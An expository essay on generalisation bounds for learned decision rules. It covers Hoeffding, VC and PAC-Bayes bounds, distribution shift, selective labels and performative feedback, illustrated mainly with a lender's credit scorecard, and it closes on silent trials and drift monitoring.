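# Performance guarantees for learned decision rules when populations change and people respond

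## What a generalisation bound promises

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to past cases will also work on new ones. Its central results are generalisation bounds, which are proved limits on how far a rule's average loss over a whole population can exceed its average loss on the sample it was fitted to. Banks, hospitals, courts, schools and online platforms use learned policies, which are rules fitted to data that turn the facts on file about a case into a decision. A bound gives such an institution a reason to trust a rule on people who are not in its records, but only if the new people come from the same source as the old ones. Populations change, and decisions alter the people they concern and the data that later rules learn from. How much of the guarantee still holds under these changes, and what else could justify a learned policy,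 are disputed questions, and both depend on what the original proofs establish.

### From past loans to future applicants

A lender has records of n past loans. Each record contains the borrower's features x (income, existing debt, missed payments) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within two years and 0 if the borrower repaid. The lender wants a rule h that predicts from a new applicant's features whether that person will default. The lender will refuse anyone the rule predicts will default.

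A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of the rule, R(h), is its average loss over the distribution of cases on which the lender will use it. The sample error, R̂(h), is its average loss on the n records. The lender cares about the risk but can compute only the sample error, because it does not know the distribution.

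The usual way to get a rule is empirical risk minimisation, which means fixing a hypothesis class H (a set of candidate rules, such as all scorecards of a certain form) and picking the candidate with the lowest sample error. The chosen rule may have the lowest sample error only by luck.

Take the easy case before the dangerous one. Suppose a consultant wrote a single rule down before anyone looked at the records. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be its losses on them. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and each has mean R. For any s > 0, the sample error exceeds the risk by at least ε exactly when exp(s·Σ(Zᵢ − R)) reaches exp(snε). Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches the level a with probability at most m/a) then gives

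P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s·Σ(Zᵢ − R))].

Because the draws are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n separate expectations. Because each loss lies in an interval of length 1, a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding's caps every factor at exp(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most exp(−snε + ns²/8), and the choice s = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2nε²). The same argument works for a sample error that is too low, which is the direction that hurts a lender. Adding the two gives Hoeffding's inequality:

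P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between sample error and risk is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.014. If the consultant's rule misjudged 8% of the past loans, the lender can put the rule's risk between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of features.

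A lender that searches for its rule cannot use this figure. Imagine a million rules that each predict default by tossing a coin for every borrower. All have a risk of 0.5, but on 10,000 records the luckiest of them will show a sample error of about 0.476, and empirical risk minimisation will select it. The repair is to demand that the sample error be close to the risk for every rule in H at once, so that it is also close for whichever rule wins. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however much the events overlap. This is the union bound. Applied to the |H| events "the sample error of h misses its risk by more than ε", it gives a total failure probability of at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), and hence, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rules together,

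gap ≤ √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)).

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) describes the logarithm of |H| as the penalty for searching over the class. With a million rules and 10,000 loans, the gap is about 0.030, only slightly more than double the gap for one rule. The table gives the gap for other cases, at δ = 0.05.

| Number of rules searched | 1,000 loans | 10,000 loans | 100,000 loans |
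|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 1 million | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 1 million million | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.013 |

This also gives a guarantee for the selected rule. Let ĥ be the rule with the lowest sample error and h* the rule in H with the lowest risk. If sample error and risk differ by at most ε for every rule in H, then R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε. With a million scorecards, the risk of the lender's choice is, with 95% confidence, within about 0.06 of the lowest in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a smaller bound for the average shortfall over samples, √(ln|H|/(2n)), which is about 0.026 here. Both figures are relative to the best scorecard in the class, which may itself be bad.

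### Classes too large to count

Most useful classes of rules are infinite, such as scorecards with real-valued weights, and a bound that depends on ln|H| is then useless. But on any finite set of borrowers, these scorecards produce only finitely many patterns of predictions, and two rules with the same pattern have the same sample error. The theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis therefore counts patterns instead of rules.

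A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. With two features, a linear scorecard divides the plane with a straight line. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not on one line, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so the VC dimension is 3. With d features it is d + 1. The VC dimension does not always match the number of parameters. Zhao's example is the family of rules that take the sign of sin(ax), which has a single parameter a but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points.

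The number of patterns can double with each new borrower until the sample size reaches the VC dimension. Beyond that, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits growth to a polynomial. A class of VC dimension k produces at most (em/k)^k patterns on m points, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The proof replaces the unknown risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only 2n cases matter, and takes a union bound over the patterns on those cases. For a linear scorecard with 20 features and 10,000 loans, the logarithm of the number of patterns on the 20,000 cases is at most about 165, compared with about 13,900 if every pattern were possible. The figure 165 replaces the ln|H| used for a finite class, with somewhat worse constants.

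Rademacher complexity is based on typical sets of borrowers, rather than the worst set anyone could assemble, as VC dimension is. Each case in a sample from the actual distribution is given a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity, 𝔑, is the average of the strongest alignment between those signs and the errors of any rule in the class. It measures how well the class fits pure noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most 2𝔑 + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where the second term is the same 0.014 as before. A class flexible enough to produce any pattern of errors has a complexity of about one half, so the bound exceeds 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1, so it excludes nothing.

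These results all share a form that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the tolerance ε and "probably" to the confidence 1 − δ. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a learner working from random examples can hope for no more than this, because the sample may be misleading by chance and may omit rare kinds of case. In the simplest version, some rule in H makes no mistakes, and the learner picks any rule that fits the sample perfectly. The probability that a rule with risk above ε makes no errors on n independent cases is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so (1/ε)·ln(|H|/δ) examples are enough. For a million rules, a risk of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 1,682 loans. With real borrowers, two people with identical files can have different outcomes, so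 no rule is perfect and the slower square-root rate applies. PAC learning is possible for a class, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### Where each assumption enters

The proof uses the independence of the draws to split the expectation into a product. Independence is a strong assumption for loans because borrowers share an economy. A lender whose records all come from one good year has data on many borrowers but roughly one state of the economy. If the losses on any two loans have a correlation of only 0.01, the average over 10,000 loans varies about as much as an average over 99 independent ones. With 99 loans instead of 10,000, the formula for a single rule gives a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.014.

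The assumption of one fixed distribution is easier to miss. In the proof, R is the expected loss under the distribution that supplied the lender's records. The lender reads R as the average loss on future applicants. The two are sure to be equal only if future applicants come from that same distribution, and the proof gives no reason to think they will. A change in who applies, or in how applicants' circumstances affect repayment, can make the two differ, and the lender's own decisions may do the same.

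Hoeffding's lemma requires losses to lie in a known range. If the lender measures losses in pounds instead of errors and can lose at most £20,000 on a loan, the gap grows in proportion to the range, from 0.014 to about £272 per loan. If losses have no upper limit, this proof gives no bound, because a rare, very large loss missing from the sample could dominate the average.

The bound for one rule also required that the rule not depend on the cases used to judge it, and the most common safeguard in practice is based on this requirement. The lender sets some records aside, fits its model on the rest by any method, and computes the error on the records it held back. For those records the finished model is a rule fixed in advance, so 10,000 held-back loans give a gap of 0.014 however many parameters the model has. With this hold-out bound, a lender with cases to spare doesn't need VC dimension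 to certify one finished model. The bound fails if the lender looks at the test error, adjusts the model and tests again on the same cases, because the test set has then become part of the fitting. The lender can still use the held-back cases to choose among a fixed list of m finished models, provided it widens the gap by applying the union bound over m. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version for a lender that trains m methods on half of its n records and picks the one with the lowest error on the other half. The expected risk then exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln m/n), or about 0.021 for a hundred methods and 10,000 records.

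The theorem holds for any bounded loss, even one that poorly reflects the harm done by wrong decisions, so a rule can satisfy a tight bound on its error rate and still be the wrong rule to use. The error rate counts refusing an applicant who would have repaid the same as approving a loan that defaults, although the lender might forgo £400 in the first case and lose £5,000 in the second. Neither figure includes the applicant's own loss.

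### No free lunch

The bounds hold for every distribution, but they do not prove by mathematics alone that learning from experience works. The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, from the 1990s, show why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who tries to predict on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction, sensible or perverse, gets all three mornings right in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in three histories, and gets every morning wrong in one, so its average error over the eight histories is one half. The general theorem for classification is that every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases it has not yet seen, averaged uniformly over all possible relations between features and labels.

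Wolpert concluded that no algorithm is better justified than any other before the data come in. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he still holds that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's when the two used different learning procedures. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the conclusion depends entirely on the uniform average. Weighting all histories equally assumes that past cases carry no information about future ones, which makes learning impossible, so it is no surprise that all methods do equally badly. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify this weighting and has not done so.

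A weaker theorem holds without the weighting. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some distribution on which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the learner sees no more than half of the possible kinds of case. For any algorithm there is then a distribution on which its expected risk is above one quarter, although another algorithm has zero risk. This is consistent with the bounds above, because empirical risk minimisation takes the class H as input as well as the data, and the bound compares the selected rule with the best in H. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single H contains a good rule for every world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the resulting justification model-relative, meaning that if the lender has reason to think that some scorecard in its class predicts default well,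 it has reason to trust the scorecard that fits best. Choosing the scorecard with the highest sample error is not equally justified, because it provably leads towards the worst in the class.

This verdict seems right, but the lender must still defend its choice of class on other grounds. It must also defend the assumption that its data are independent draws from one source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this assumption can be relaxed to stationarity (roughly, that the process keeps the same statistical properties over time) "but not much beyond".

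### Reliability of a method and the single decision

The 95% in a generalisation bound is a probability over the drawing of samples. If many lenders each drew 10,000 loans from the same population and ran the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a sample error within the stated distance of the risk. For one lender with one sample, the bound has either held or failed, and the lender cannot tell which from the sample. The lender's confidence rests on the procedure's reliability across samples. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher, and Sanjeev Kulkarni, an engineer, approach the problem of induction through this kind of reliability in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that statistical inferences are inductions "deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions of stochastic models". If those assumptions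 are false of the lender's situation, the deduction is still valid, but its guarantee does not apply to the lender.

The theorem is even less relevant to an applicant who asks why the lender refused her, because risk is an average over applicants. A rule with a risk of 8% might be wrong about half of the recently self-employed, if they make up 5% of applicants, and about 5.8% of everyone else. The bound on the overall risk is the same whether or not such a group exists. The lender could bound the error for the self-employed separately, but with only 500 of them among 10,000 records, the gap grows to about 0.06. Each finer description of the applicant leaves fewer cases to average over, and a description that fits only her leaves no average at all. The lender has a reason to adopt a method that seldom errs as a policy, but the refused applicant may fairly reply that a low error rate does not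 show the decision about her to be correct.

### Large neural networks

For decades the bounds were of little use for the models that came to matter most. A neural network passes its input through layers of adjustable weights, and modern networks often have far more weights than training cases. For simple networks with p weights, the VC dimension is at most of order p·ln p, so a bound based on it only becomes informative once there are more cases than weights. Rademacher complexity seemed to offer a way around this, since training on real data might never use the network's full flexibility. Zhao recounts how Zhang and colleagues ruled this out in 2017. They replaced the labels of real images with random ones, and standard training still fitted them almost perfectly. A class that fits random labels that well has nearly the maximum Rademacher complexity. The same networks did well on new images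 when trained with the genuine labels, and the bounds, though true, could not explain why.

The solution was to stop treating all rules in the class alike. The union bound gave every rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The analyst can instead choose, before seeing the data, a code that describes each rule as a string of bits, and give a rule with an L-bit description the share δ·2^(−L). For suitable codes the shares add up to at most δ, and the one-sided gap for that rule becomes √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Picking one rule from a million takes about 20 bits, which gives the earlier result again. Even a huge network gets a useful bound if, once trained, it has a short description relative to the amount of data. This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which becomes looser the further the data move the learner from a starting distribution over rules.

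*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to obtain the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The models had to be trained in a severely restricted form to make them compressible, and they wrote poor text. The bounds also treated whole documents as the independent cases, and there are far fewer documents than tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used tokens instead, with a concentration inequality that allows each token to depend on those before it, and obtained bounds for models as large as 70 billion parameters.

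Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. Their worked example illustrates a non-vacuous bound. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, and a typical trained model has a loss of about 2 on its training text. The bound adds about 1.8, which certifies a loss of at most 3.8. This means that the model does as well on its training text as someone choosing evenly among 7 tokens, and the bound guarantees that it does no worse than choosing among about 45. The bound is informative but far looser than a hold-out test.

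The certificate covers less than the word "generalises" suggests. The expected loss in Finzi and colleagues' theorem is an average over new draws of the next token from the same source, with the contexts fixed to those in the training text. They note that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than this loss, and their bound does not cover it. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest such bounds so far for language models whose ratio of size to training data makes the best use of computing power. It encodes a model by recording part of its training. A "student" model proposes samples of text, a stronger "teacher" selects among them, and the code records only the selections. The resulting bound applies to the student, not to the teacher it imitates.

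The result closest to a learned policy is a bound for safety judges, language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe so that a system can block the unsafe ones. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, left existing judges unchanged and fitted a tiny adjustment to each, in one case only 80 bits long. On a benchmark of about 300,000 labelled examples, the adjusted judges had certified error rates between 17% and 23%. A standard method, whose adjustments took at least 800,000 bits to describe, had a certified error rate of 100%. However, the compact judges' actual error rate was 2 to 7 percentage points higher. The method gave informative bounds with as few as 792 examples and needed no held-back data, which matters where labels are scarce. It still requires the examples and the future traffic to come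 from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the monitored model, its standing instructions or its text-generation settings, or if users begin to send different prompts, and the paper's theory does not cover these cases.

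## How changing populations and deployed decisions break the bound

Let p be the distribution that the lender's records came from, and let q be the distribution of the people the lender will judge. If q differs from p, which is called distribution shift, the proof does not limit how far a rule's risk on q can exceed its risk on p. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, mentions an extreme case in which q reverses every label and leaves the features unchanged. A rule with 8% error on p would then have 92% error on q. Less extreme shifts differ in which part of the distribution changes.

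### Changes from outside

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the types of shift using two equivalent ways to factor the joint distribution of features x and outcomes y. The first, p(x)·p(y|x), is the mix of applicants times the default rate for each kind of applicant. The second, p(y)·p(x|y), is the overall default rate times the distribution of files among defaulters and among repayers.

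For example, a scorecard might predict default for anyone with a missed payment on file. We assume for now that the lender's records cover every kind of applicant. In those records, 11% of people have a missed payment, and 59% of them default, compared with 4% of everyone else. The table shows how the same scorecard performs under three hypothetical changes.

| | Share with a missed payment | Default rate | Scorecard's error rate |
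|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's records | 11% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Covariate shift | 17% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| Label shift | 17% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Concept shift | 11% | 15.4% | 13.4% |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the lender might start advertising on a comparison site that attracts more people with a missed payment. Each kind of applicant defaults as often as before, but the scorecard misclassifies 41% of those with a missed payment and only 4% of the rest, so its overall error rate rises. The lender can correct its estimate of the error rate by weighting each old record by q(x)/p(x), which here is about 1.55 for people with a missed payment and 0.93 for the others. This works only if every kind of new applicant already appears in the records.

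Label shift changes the joint distribution from p(y)·p(x|y) to q(y)·p(x|y). Suppose a recession doubles the default rate, but the applications of defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with a missed payment defaults rises from 59% to 76%. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x), which covariate shift holds fixed.

In both cases, the share of applicants with a missed payment rises to 17%. A lender whose new loans are still outstanding can see this share but not the outcomes, so it must choose between forecasting 13% and 20% defaults. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two types of shift. The lender needs an outside reason to believe either one, and both may be wrong. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that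 neither assumption is enough by itself for common tasks, and studies a wider class of shifts that includes both.

Pure concept shift changes the joint distribution from p(x)·p(y|x) to p(x)·q(y|x). If mortgage rates rise, for example, applicants with clean files might default 10% of the time instead of 4%. Their files look the same as before, so a lender that monitors only the files won't detect the change until borrowers default.

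People wholly absent from the records are a harder problem. Suppose a rule has 8% error on its source, and the lender then expands into a new region that supplies 10% of its applicants. Let e be the unknown error rate there. The error on everyone is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × e,

and because e can be anything from 0 to 100%, the total can be anything from 7.2% to 17.2%. With 10,000 loans from the old region the lender knows the 8% only to within 1.4 percentage points, which widens the range to between 5.9% and 18.5%. More loans from the old region would bring the range back towards 7.2% to 17.2% but never inside it, since none of them bears on e. A hold-out test on old records is no help for the same reason. Loans in the new region would help quickly. By the bound for a single rule, 500 of them would fix e to within about 6 points, and so fix its contribution to the total to within 0.6.

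### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to that person. Its repayment records therefore come from p(x, y | accepted), while its applicants come from p(x, y). Outcomes observed only for cases that an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge denies bail and detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that person would have returned for trial.

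Outcomes can be missing for most of the population. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 2012 applications to the American online lender LendingClub. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. The other 337,277 applicants have no repayment outcome. Without further assumptions, the default rate if everyone had received a loan could be anywhere between 2% and 89%.

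Such a lender may never correct a mistake. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a year, 200 of them from people who recently arrived in the country, and nine in ten applicants in each group would repay. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%. Its early records include only 20 recent arrivals, and 8 of them defaulted after a factory closed, so it estimates the group's chance at 60% and refuses them all. Every year it lends to the other 800 applicants, and 720 repay. After ten years it has 8,000 new records, but its estimate for recent arrivals still depends on the same 20 loans. The rule is wrong for 10% of borrowers but 26% of all applicants, because each year 80 borrowers default and the lender refuses 180 recent arrivals who would have repaid. Excessive optimism about a risky group would be easier to correct, because the lender would make the loans and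 see the defaults.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this persistent exclusion "censoring" and simulate several ways it can begin. In one simulation, the initial data contained no successful members of a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group in every round, despite regular retraining. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. The AUC was 0.811 on the data the system had collected but 0.660 on the full population. A system that started from representative data scored 0.795 on its collected data and 0.756 on the full population, so a comparison based on collected data would have favored the worse system. A single round of stricter approvals had a similar effect, with an AUC of 0.790 on the collected data and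 0.638 on the full population.

This result can occur even if the population never reacts to the lender. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model fitted only to accepted cases can be as far from the correct model as the class of models allows. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but the first model accepts only the tenth of applicants who have a certain feature. Because these applicants all repay, retraining gives that feature the largest weight available, although the best weight for the full population is zero. The example depends on a very restricted class of models and does not show that retraining usually fails this badly.

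The most direct result on what happens to the bound comes from Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*. Their lender begins with n independent past cases, sets a minimum credit score, and from then on sees outcomes only above it. The data as a whole are no longer i.i.d., but the cases below the threshold are i.i.d. among themselves, and so are those above. Yang and colleagues bound the error in each region separately and then join the pieces. Let α be the true share of people below the threshold, m the number of initial cases there, and k the number of later loans above it. They do this separately for defaulters and repayers. The probability that the estimated distribution of credit scores is wrong by η or more at any point is at most

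2·exp(−2m(η − |α − m/n|)² / min(α, m/n)²) + 2·exp(−2(n − m + k)(η − 2|α − m/n|)² / min(1 − α, 1 − m/n)²).

The term |α − m/n| appears because the lender must also estimate how many people fall on each side of the threshold. As k grows, the term for accepted applicants shrinks to zero, but the term for rejected applicants does not contain k. With η = 0.03 and 1,000 initial cases, exactly half of them below the threshold as in the population, the term for rejected applicants stays at about 0.055 however many loans the lender makes. The error persists because the lender gets no new information from below the threshold, although a constant term in an upper limit would not prove this by itself.

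Yang and colleagues convert this result into a bound on the gap between a classifier's sample error and its risk, and compare it with four older bounds in a simulation with 50,000 new arrivals. Three of the older bounds fell below the true gap, so the guarantees they gave were false. The fourth was very loose, and it too falls below the true gap as arrivals accumulate.

The remedy they analyse is exploration, or accepting some applicants whom the rule would reject. If the lender accepts a random fraction of applicants in a band just below the threshold, the error term for that band shrinks as their outcomes arrive. The term for people below the band remains. Exploration also loosens the bound slightly, because the bound must combine three regions instead of two. In one simulation, the lender had to accept about 10% of the band before the bound became tighter than with no exploration, and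 accepting about 20% did almost as well as accepting everyone in it. These percentages are specific to the invented distribution of scores used in the simulation. The theorem also assumes a single feature, a fixed threshold, an unchanging population and an i.i.d. initial sample. Many lenders cannot meet the last condition, because loan officers were already turning people away when the earliest records were made.

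Lenders more often fill the gap by estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants, which they call *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes methods that do this by reweighting the accepted applicants or extrapolating from them. Simple versions assume covariate shift, so that a refused applicant would have been as likely to repay as an accepted one with the same file. The assumption is false if loan officers refused people for something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down, and lenders can't detect this from the records.

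### Applicants and outcomes that respond

Applicants may also change what they put on file once they know what the lender rewards. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of someone who opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming better able to repay. The population then depends on the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write this dependence as a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying model θ. The lender's records come from D(φ), where φ is the model it used before. A bound computed from those records for a new model θ applies to the risk of θ on D(φ), but a lender that deploys θ will face the risk of θ on D(θ), which is called the performative risk of θ.

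Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish gaming, which changes both p(x) and p(y|x), from real improvement, which changes only p(x). In the missed-payment scorecard example, suppose a random half of the applicants with a missed payment get it removed from their files but their finances don't change. The overall default rate stays at 10%, but people with clean files now default 7% of the time instead of 4%, and the scorecard's error rises from 8% to 9%. If the same people had instead improved their finances and then defaulted no more often than others with clean files, the files would look the same, but the error would have fallen to 6%.

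The decision d can also change the outcome, so that p(y|x) becomes p(y|x, d). Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that grants a loan to a high-risk applicant at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose a borrower would default with probability 8% at the ordinary rate and 14% at the higher one. If the lender wrongly predicts 14% at the ordinary rate and therefore charges the higher one, its prediction will appear accurate. In medicine the effect is often the opposite, because a correct warning of disease prompts treatment that prevents it, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

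Economists and sociologists knew of this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with authority would change the economic activity it predicted, and that economic forecasting was therefore impossible with theory and statistics alone. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he meant a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, and his example was a bank run. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, replied that a public forecast can still be correct. For example, if a candidate's vote share is 30% plus half of whatever share the pollster publishes, a forecast of 60% comes true. Such a forecast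 always exists when the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, but may not exist otherwise. If the candidate gets 60% after any forecast up to 50%, and 40% after any higher one because supporters stay at home, every forecast is wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that real reactions are seldom continuous enough for the theorem to apply, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani showed only that the forecast exists, not how to compute it. In 1976 Robert Lucas applied the problem to policy advice, arguing that statistical relationships estimated under one policy will change under another because people adjust their decisions to the policy. His critique also applies to the lender's scorecard if the lender estimated the weight on credit lines when nobody had a reason to open extra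 ones.

### Where feedback enters the decision process

A feedback loop exists when a decision affects something that later decisions depend on. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on systems with these loops and sorted them by the stage that the decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision affects | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
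| Individual | The applicant's real circumstances | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | What the file records | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays | A higher interest rate leads to default |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only accepted applicants supply repayment records |

Several loops can operate at once, and lending can involve all five. Gaming belongs to the feature loop, while genuinely improving one's finances to qualify belongs to the individual loop. Selective labels produce the model loop even if nobody changes their behaviour. The outcome loop closes only if the lender reuses the altered outcomes, for instance to refit its scorecard.

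Feedback loops can make matters better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users that recommends one item. When users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained, one group shrank from 504 members to 89. In another simulation, the platform at first underestimated that group's interest in the item, and the feature loop removed the error because each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation. These results follow from the behaviour the simulations assumed, so they do not indicate how strong such loops are in reality.

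Some changes in a lender's population would happen under any scorecard, and others happen because of the scorecard it uses. If D_t(θ) is the population at date t under scorecard θ, outside change is how D_t(θ) varies over time with the scorecard fixed, and caused change is how it differs between scorecards at the same date. New records can help a lender adjust to a recession, but they help less with changes the lender causes, because each new scorecard may change the population again.

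A lender can rarely separate the effects of outside changes from those of its own decisions using its ordinary records. Suppose it introduces a scorecard with higher interest rates in January, just as a recession begins, and defaults rise from 10% to 13%. If it uses only one scorecard at a time, it cannot tell how much of the three-point rise came from the recession and how much from its higher rates. To find out, it could keep the old scorecard for a random half of applicants. If 12% of borrowers default under the old scorecard and 13% under the new one, two points came from outside changes and one from the change of scorecard. This comparison still misses effects that reach both halves. For example, advice on how to pass the new scorecard may spread to applicants whom the lender still judges by the old one.

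## The view that testing, monitoring and retraining are enough

Most operators of learned decision rules test a rule on recent cases from the place where they will use it, watch its errors after launch, and refit it when the errors grow. They do not try to prove how it will perform in the future. Owners of pressure gauges likewise have them recalibrated every year instead of proving that they will stay accurate. A hold-out test on last year's loans does not cover next year's applicants, but a lender can repeat the test next year and learn how its rule is doing without a theorem. Defenders of this approach add that the rule only has to do better than the loan officer, judge or doctor who would otherwise decide.

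### Testing at the place of use

Many organisations buy their models, and the vendor's accuracy figures usually come from other populations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns buyers against relying on them. One of its examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In outside tests, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital can check for this kind of failure before launch by running the model on its own past patients. Under the bound for a single rule, 2,000 patients are enough to measure the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

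Local records can still mislead if the test cases come from the same batch as the training cases. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, the model had an AUC of 0.90. The team then ran a silent trial from August to December 2020, recording the model's predictions for new patients but hiding them from the clinicians. In this trial the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

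The new patients were younger, and the proportion with each kidney obstructed had changed, so the team gave the model each patient's age and kidney side. The AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers had found this repair by experimenting on the trial's own cases, so they retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 new patients, where the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. A theorem about shifts in age or disease would not have covered a change of file format. The silent trial exposed the fault before any clinician could act on a wrong prediction.

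*STEP* (2026), a paper on software for silent trials in pathology, points out that such trials also reveal whether the data a model needs arrive in time for the decision. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some of the trials in the review used measures with no clinical value, and no formal guidelines exist. A vendor's statement that its product has passed a silent trial therefore means little until the buyer knows what the trial measured.

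### How long an alarm takes

After launch, the operator compares the rule's current error rate with its original one. Suppose the lender makes 200 loans a month, all to people it predicts will repay. Its error rate on these loans is then the share whose borrowers default within a year. That rate has been 8%, and the lender wants to know if it rises to 10%.

The lender must choose how often to tolerate a false alarm and how often to catch a real rise. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the power of the test, the number of loans it needs is approximately

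n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution, which exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time and by more than 0.842 standard deviations 20% of the time. With p₀ = 0.08 and p₁ = 0.10, n is 1,221, and the lender raises the alarm if more than about 9.3% of those loans default.

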